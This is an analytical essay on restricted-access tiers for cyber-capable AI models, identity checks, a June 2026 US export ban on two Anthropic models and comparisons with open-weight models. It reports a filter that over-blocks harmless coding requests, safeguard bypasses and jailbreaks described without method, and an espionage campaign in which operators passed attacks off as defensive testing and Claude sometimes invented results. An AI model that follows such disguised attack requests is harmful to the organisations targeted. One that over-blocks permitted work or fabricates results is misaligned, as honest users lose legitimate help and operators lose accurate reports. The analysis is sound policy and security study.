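Access also depends on a customer's location and owners. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

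### What the rules test

| Basis of the rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personal identity | Photo ID for individuals in Defense Access; identity checks for individuals in Daybreak Blue |
| Organisation | Daybreak Red; Red Team Access; Specialized Access |
| Nationality | Anthropic's bar on majority Chinese-owned companies; the US order of June 2026 |
| Place | No commercial sales of Claude in China; approved networks for GPT-6 Cyber |

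The June order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists extradition among its criteria. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude a Chinese-owned security firm in Rotterdam, although Dutch police could arrest its staff as easily as anyone else's. Both companies also reserve their most permissive tiers for organisations. If legal reach were the main concern, an independent researcher who has submitted a passport and a selfie would be a safer customer than a company with 75 users. This preference makes more sense as a way of preventing misuse, because an employer can supervise its staff and has contracts to lose.

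### Which links the checks strengthen

An identity check mainly helps the supplier know who the user is, which is the first step in bringing a user within reach of the law. It works best for individuals. When an organisation applies to Anthropic, Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant, but the organisation's administrators then give access to colleagues. An investigator might need the employer's help to find out which of them sent a request.

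Secure logins help with the third link, tracing misuse to a person. Requiring a physical security key makes it less likely that an account will be stolen, so its owner can less plausibly blame misuse on a thief.

The second link, noticing the misuse, depends on monitoring. Suppose a penetration tester develops an exploit for one client and uses it a year later to rob another company. The developer's logs would show a normal job. Keeping records for 30 days would also help little in a case like that of Williams, whose thefts went unnoticed for 30 months, unless the developer had flagged his requests and kept them longer.

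None of these checks makes a government more willing to prosecute or helps police take a suspect into custody. Refusing sales in China does remove some people whom American police couldn't arrest, but it excludes them rather than deterring them. Deterrence also depends on offenders' awareness of the risk, which is weaker than it could be because the published rules hardly mention prosecution. Anthropic warns that it may narrow or withdraw a member's access. OpenAI requires users to accept a policy against cyber abuse, but it doesn't promise in its guide to Daybreak that it will report offenders to the police.

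Either company could still report a crime. OpenAI has said since 2025 that it may refer users to the police if they pose an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, and Anthropic shares technical evidence about some abuse with the authorities. A public promise to report serious cyber misuse would be easy to make and might deter a professional with a career to lose, though probably not someone who has decided, as Williams did, that nobody will notice.

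### Prosecutions and Microsoft's lawsuit

No verified user is publicly known to have been prosecuted for misusing one of these schemes. This doesn't yet show that the users are honest or that the threat of prosecution is empty, because OpenAI's scheme is only ten months old and cybercrime cases often take years. Police have caught people who misused ordinary AI services. In October 2024, for example, a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended prison sentence for creating malware with the help of generative AI.

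In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten unnamed people over a service that sold illicit access to Microsoft-hosted AI models. The group had used login keys stolen from paying customers, and the service's users made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

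American police could arrest the two people in the United States, and Britain could extradite or try the defendant there. The other three are much harder to reach. The United States has no extradition treaty with Iran or Vietnam, and it suspended its treaty with Hong Kong in 2020. A civil court needs less cooperation than a prosecutor, since it can sometimes let a claimant serve papers by email and rule against a defendant who never replies. But it would be hard to collect damages in Tehran.

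The suit seemed to frighten some of the group. Microsoft reported that after the website was seized, members speculated about who had been identified, and some emailed the company's lawyers to blame others. But losing the website also took away part of the group's business, so any fall in abuse could have come from exclusion rather than deterrence.

Microsoft's records would at first have pointed to the customers whose keys the group had stolen. A verified identity is useful evidence only if the account is hard to steal. Anthropic already limits some login keys to seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

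### How often restricted access has leaked

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people outside Glasswing, in a private online forum, gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and then used it regularly. They reportedly didn't use it for cyber work, and Anthropic was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The harm may have been small, but the reported access happened even though the scheme had only about 50 members and the developer considered the model dangerous.

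Users have evaded the regional bar on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

These accounts were for Claude's general service, so they are weak evidence of how many impostors would pass the checks for a restricted tier. They do show what a determined company can do when it can easily replace each account. Anthropic traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, so a provider can sometimes identify users without checking their passports. But breaking a supplier's terms of service is not necessarily a crime, and China is unlikely to hand anyone over for it.

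OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published how many verified users they later removed, so outsiders can't calculate a leakage rate. A larger scheme is more likely to leak even if each member is very reliable. Suppose all of Glasswing's roughly 200 members move to Specialized Access and each fill their 25 places, for about 5,000 users in total. If each user has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, it is over 99%.

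A leak of this kind does less lasting damage than a cracked copy of a program such as Brute Ratel, because Anthropic still controls the model and can close the account. But it can't recall an exploit the intruder has already obtained.

### Privacy and fairness

Linking names to requests creates a record of what security researchers are working on. The record may include unfixed flaws in a client's network, which would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. It could also let a government see which researchers are studying its spyware. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and systems that analyse usage without exposing individual conversations.

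Developers can also leave the data with the customer. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store it on cloud systems they control, and organisations already exempt from data retention can use the verification programme for internal work without having their data retained. These arrangements protect confidential work but can make it harder for the developer to notice or prove misuse. Large organisations are the most likely to negotiate exemptions, so they may leave less evidence than freelancers.

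Access to the tiers is also unequal. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not the tier for exploit development, however good their record. Certificates cost money and are harder to get in some countries than others. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and review some applicants individually. Anthropic's rules for small firms partly address this, but they don't help someone who works alone, or a researcher in China whose discoveries might protect software used everywhere.

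Developers can reasonably reply that most defensive work, such as a hospital checking its patches, doesn't need the top tier. But that reply is weak for a freelance researcher who has to write an exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious. Developers could offer such researchers access for a single project, under their own names and with full logging. This would exclude fewer honest users and also test whether a known identity restrains the people given access.

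Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government raise a different objection, which is that the American officials who examine an application may have interests other than preventing crime. A French electricity company that wants Specialized Access must accept their scrutiny. But these officials may also know things about an applicant that Anthropic couldn't discover, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. That could make the review worthwhile for tools that can damage a power grid, but it would hardly justify reviewing ordinary bug hunters this way.

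## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models

In June 2026 American officials required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, whatever checks that person had passed. The requirement lasted 18 days. It was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it tests how well nationality indicates whether the law can reach a user.

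### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against dangerous cyber work, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

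Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the Treasury secretary, which set off a 24-hour scramble (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models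 running.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still working out with the government when Glasswing's foreign members could have Mythos 5, although the company no longer needed a licence.

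### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to bypass the public control list and privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

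Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation makes sense if the concern is Chinese spying, but it is a strange basis for denying access to a hospital in Denmark.

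Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they requested the evidence of a military intelligence risk and asked whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technology.

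### Is an answer an export?

Both grounds apply only if there is an export. When a researcher in London sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on the company's servers and only its answer goes to London.

For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model counts as a release. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

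The Bureau had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls. This suggests that many legislators thought the Bureau lacked the power to control it, though legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

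The government could make two arguments in reply, the first about what the model writes. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so some answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But that would justify blocking only those answers, which Fable 5's filters already aimed to do. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that the filters were inadequate.

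The second argument is that a rival could copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a huge number of its answers. Chinese companies have used fraudulent accounts for this purpose, so the risk is real. The Harvard Law Review essay compares such copying to reconstructing source code from compiled software, which a skilled engineer can do with much effort. The deemed-export rule nevertheless exempts compiled software.

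The critics have the better case on ordinary use of a model, but the department's case would be stronger for a foreign employee who handles the weights. No court has settled the question, so the department could send another company a similar letter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

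### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after the company refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities.

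A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. Anthropic said in its statement that evening that it had seen only a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. For one flaw, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit it. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, foreign attackers could still get everything in that report from other models despite the ban, and an American licence requirement would not stop anyone from using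 a Chinese model.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The test covered only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more determined attacker might have got further with the same method. Officials published no comparable evidence for their claim that the bypass gave access to all of Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extraordinarily strong.

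Some officials may also have worried about links to China. Semafor reported that the government thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecoms company. That would help explain why the ban covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that accounts of a Chinese connection rely on anonymous sources.

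If the bypass was the main problem, a ban on foreign access was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The letter protected the public from misuse by Americans only because Anthropic had to block all users. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted the model offline quickly and export law was the fastest tool they had.

### Four people and one rule

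American export rules treat people as foreign if they are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Whether someone is foreign in this sense is a different question from whether the law can reach them, as four hypothetical users illustrate.

| User | Under the June rule | Can the law reach this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer on a work visa in California | Excluded | Yes, without extradition |
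| Security researcher in London | Excluded | Yes, in most cases |
| Ransomware criminal in Russia | Excluded, unless he poses as an American | No, while he stays there |
| Disloyal American employee | Admitted | Yes, once somebody notices |

The FBI can arrest the engineer in California. A colleague with a green card could use Fable 5 under the rule, yet the engineer has at least as much reason to fear prosecution as the colleague does, since a conviction could also cost him his visa. The rule does even more damage inside Anthropic because, as Rozenshtein points out, it might exclude researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

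British police could arrest the researcher in London, and a British court could try her or send her to the United States, so she has almost as much to fear from the law as an American in Ohio. Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. On a literal reading of the letter, the institute's staff, who were also foreign, would have needed a licence to continue that work.

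Only the criminal in Russia would be refused under both the ban and a test of legal reach, but he is also the least likely to give his real nationality. He could have passed a superficial check with a fake American company, like those used to obtain Brute Ratel licences. A proper identity check would make this harder, but a supplier can run one on every customer without refusing the honest researcher in London.

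The American employee passes a nationality test, as Joshua Schulte would have before he gave the CIA's hacking tools to WikiLeaks. A rule based on legal reach would also admit such a person, because the law can reach him. Knowing his nationality doesn't help a supplier notice what he is doing.

Anderljung and Hazell's third ratio compares the misuses a rule catches with the legitimate uses it wrongly catches. Suppose 80% of would-be misusers and 70% of honest users are foreign. A ban on foreign users then scores 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.1, hardly better than refusing people at random. It would score only 1.4 even if every misuser were foreign. A rule that refused users in countries that do not extradite scored 6 in the earlier example. All these percentages are invented, but nationality will always score badly for a product whose honest users mostly live abroad.

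Nationality is a more sensible test if the aim is to stop espionage, because a foreign government can give orders to its citizens or threaten their families. But a government with that aim can restrict only the citizens of countries it distrusts. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of advanced models' weights, gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, whereas the June letter treated Britain the same as Russia.

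Checking nationality would also have been a huge task. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs up to $2, so checking 200 million users could cost as much as $400 million. A foreign passport also doesn't show whether its holder has a green card. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban to let it collect citizenship data, presumably to prepare for such checks.

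The exemption of 26 June based access on a list of approved employers instead of nationality, much as trusted access schemes do. The Californian engineer could use Mythos 5 again if his company was on the list. A Londoner employed by a listed American bank apparently could too, since the exemption covered approved organisations' foreign employees, but an American at an unlisted firm still could not.

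### What foreign users lost

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no claim under their contracts. Legion told the court that losing the models was threatening its survival. Axios wrote that the ban had stunted the cyber capabilities of America's allies.

The immediate damage to foreign defenders was probably small. The two models had been out for only three days, and Anthropic's older ones remained available, so a Danish hospital was about as well equipped on 13 June as it had been on 8 June. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. The danger would grow if defenders came to depend on a model to find flaws and then lost it while attackers kept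 theirs.

The ban did more harm to trust. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would bar Britain from America's best models (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

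One response is "sovereign AI", AI that a country controls itself. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than satellite navigation. The cost of training a leading model grows 2 to 3.5 times each year, so a country that could just afford one today would need 8 to 43 times as much in three years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend more modest steps, such as negotiating guarantees of access, sharing capacity with neighbours and running open-weight models on domestic computers.

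A ban meant to keep a model away from attackers could push users towards open-weight models that nobody monitors. If a company in Jakarta moves from Claude to an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside supplier sees its requests, keeps logs or can close its account. CEPA, a think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, expects the same. He cites night vision equipment and communications satellites as earlier cases in which strict controls encouraged foreign alternatives. Neither gives figures for customers who have left because of the ban, and Anthropic's prompt return may have kept many from leaving.

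### The conditions for lifting the ban

In return for an end to the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. It also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. Other developers faced similar pressure. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported that the company called such reviews unsustainable.

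Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which affects honest users everywhere.

The duty to report malicious activity may deter misuse more than the ban did. If Anthropic tells the government about a crime it has noticed, investigators can act on it, which gives the engineer in California more reason to be careful. But the duty is a condition in a letter to Anthropic that few users will have read about, so the effect may be small. It is also unclear whether Anthropic must name individual customers, since the wording 9to5Mac quotes from the letter is only "malicious activity".

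### Did the ban prevent an attack?

There is no public evidence that the ban deterred misuse. The government has not named an attacker, a victim or a plot. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a bypass leading to a harmful result. Rasser, writing in late July, still didn't know whether any third party had validated the claims behind the ban.

The lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing happened. Officials may know of a plan that they can't discuss without exposing their sources, and no one can observe who would have misused a model that is offline. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by publishing a count of other uses of the same bypass in the three days between the launch and the shutdown. It keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could have searched for them in June. That would reveal whether anyone besides the testers had found the bypass. If many accounts had, the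 shutdown might have been justified until the new filter was ready. Since July, the filter, rather than any limit on users' nationality, has closed that gap.

### Rules issued since

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a standing rule on remote access to chips, rather than to models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and also requires licences for most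 shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

This rule depends on where a company is based, so it affects a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Rotterdam but not a Chinese engineer who works for a Dutch firm. Because the licence applies to the chips, the Bureau also largely avoids the question of whether using a remote computer is itself an export. It also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The chip rule doesn't restrict foreigners who send questions to a model, so under the present rules another ban like the one in June would probably again start with a private letter to one company.

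## What attackers gain from a restricted model over the alternatives

Added uplift is what a restricted tool lets an attacker do beyond what the best freely available alternative allows. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the added uplift was close to zero for the flaws in Amazon's report.

Added uplift limits what any restriction on access can achieve. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability r when the attacker has the restricted model, and with probability a when the attacker has the best alternative. Even a perfect restriction, with no leaks or impostors, only makes attackers use the alternative. If they keep trying as often as before, it prevents

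number of attempts × (r − a)

successful attacks. If r is 65% and a is 10%, 100 attempts lead to 55 fewer successes. If a is as high as r, the restriction prevents none, however good the identity checks are. Some attackers may give up when all they can get is a tool that usually fails, and the restriction then prevents somewhat more.

The same limit applies to deterrence through a supplier's records, because someone afraid to misuse a model that logs requests can switch to one that doesn't. A general fear of the police doesn't have this limit, because a person who expects to go to prison for any break-in won't hack with any tool.

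### What the strongest models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed a cyber range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI soon found that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

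These ranges are easier than most real targets. Nobody defends them, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a way in. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about ten weeks before GPT-6 Astra, never solved it.

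In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on current, real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

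OpenAI reports that in tests by its own experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that escaped the sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer. This went further than Irregular's browser exploit, which ran with the content sandbox switched off. Together, the tests suggest that Astra can break into many ordinary systems and some well-protected ones, but not every target its user chooses.

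Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, succeeding in 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks compared with 51%. The National Cyber Security Centre noted in March that attacks by AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If that remains true, victims should notice a larger share of attacks by AI than of attacks by careful human experts, which would strengthen the second link in the chain of legal reach.

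### Exploiting flaws and finding them

To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on Mythos Preview and reaches different conclusions about these two skills.

Mythos Preview showed a large gain in writing exploits. On an index combining about 15 benchmarks, it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from three to 13 months, so there was clearly a jump, though its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

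The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. But the project also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so its members could afford to search much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget.

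For example, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The startup AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

In spring 2026, then, Anthropic was mainly withholding skill at exploitation. That skill matters a great deal for ordinary crime, because criminals can exploit flaws that are already public. Many organisations are slow to install published fixes, and a model that can turn a published flaw into a working exploit within hours gives criminals more time to attack them. The AI developers' lower tiers, which mostly let ordinary users look for flaws but block exploit development, therefore restricted the skill in which a withheld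 model would have helped attackers more.

The case for treating the two skills differently has since weakened. Irregular found that Astra discovered and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, which suggests that the newest models are also better at finding flaws.

### How open-weight models compare

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor private copies or recall them. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 that included ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target.

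The table combines results from CAISI (2026) with the overall score for American models from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
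| The Last Ones completed | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the right-hand column shows roughly what a vetted user with few restrictions, or an attacker with a very good jailbreak, could get. An ordinary customer would get much less, since GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards completed hardly any of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so an attacker with an ordinary account and no jailbreak might have been better off with Kimi K3 in July, even though it was the weaker model.

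A jailbroken public model is another alternative to a restricted one. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring may catch some of the rest. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. Each failed jailbreak can also leave evidence linked to an account, so an attacker who fears the police has a reason to prefer an open-weight model.

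A success rate for single attempts can also exaggerate added uplift, because attackers can try again. If Kimi K3 has a one in ten chance each time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

which is about what the best closed models achieved in one. Retrying is cheap too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long run on a cyber range at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

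Retries help less against a real company, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and a model may keep failing for the same reason. Retries also can't make up for a skill the model lacks. Kimi K3's zero out of 41 is therefore stronger evidence of added uplift than its one in ten. The zero also concerns exploitation, the skill in which Mythos Preview had made the clearest advance.

### How long the lead lasts

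Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open one. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

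Moonshot removed hacking data from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights, to make it less useful to hackers, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that it was the first open-weight model to reach Claude Mythos 5's level on AISI's new ranges.

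*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the model started outside the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are too small to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each success cost about $42. Moonshot's filtering evidently left the model still capable of attacking networks, though AISI didn't test exploit development, where the filtering may have made more difference.

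Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November. But Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave its partners in April, and the lag measured from then is more than six months. A lag of four to seven months fits all these results, and five or six months is a reasonable central estimate.

By the end of 2026, Mythos 5 therefore gave attackers no more help than open-weight models against small, modestly protected networks. Astra still has a large advantage against well-secured networks, since neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved Zero Energy in 12 attempts each. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

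A delay of five or six months can still prevent harm permanently if defenders use the time to fix flaws. If a software maker uses a restricted model to find a flaw and fixes it in June, attackers can't use that flaw against updated software when an open model catches up in November. But for a hospital that never updates its computers, the delay only postpones the danger.

### Who has misused AI for hacking

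The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, disclosed in November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and passed the attacks off as defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators used mostly open-source tools and had to check Claude's work because it sometimes invented results.

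These operators were unlikely to face arrest because they worked for the Chinese state, and Anthropic's ban on sales in China hadn't kept them out. Anthropic could exclude them by closing their accounts, but how much that helped depended on what else they could use. In September 2025 the alternatives were clearly worse. By June 2026 GLM-5.2 could get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model newer than any the group could have used before Anthropic caught it. A similar campaign today could run on open-weight models that no supplier can shut down.

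Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a later case, in which suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. The report gives few details, and Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, stands to gain from such warnings. If the attackers were Chinese, they were probably beyond arrest too.

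Some criminals were easier for the law to reach. In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described someone in Britain who had used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The company thought this person couldn't have produced working malware without AI. British police could arrest such a seller, as Japanese police arrested the man convicted by a Tokyo court in 2024. The same report described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Whether the law could reach that person depends on where they live.

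These few cases can't show what share of offenders the law can reach. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, and police mostly identify people they have some chance of catching. Attackers who use open-weight models on private servers appear in neither record.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 conversations from January to July 2025, with 1,661 contributors on 21 cybercrime forums ranging from beginner sites to invitation-only communities. Contributors were increasingly curious about AI, and some tried to misuse legal tools or develop criminal ones. But they also doubted that AI worked well and worried about its effects on their business and their ability to avoid detection.

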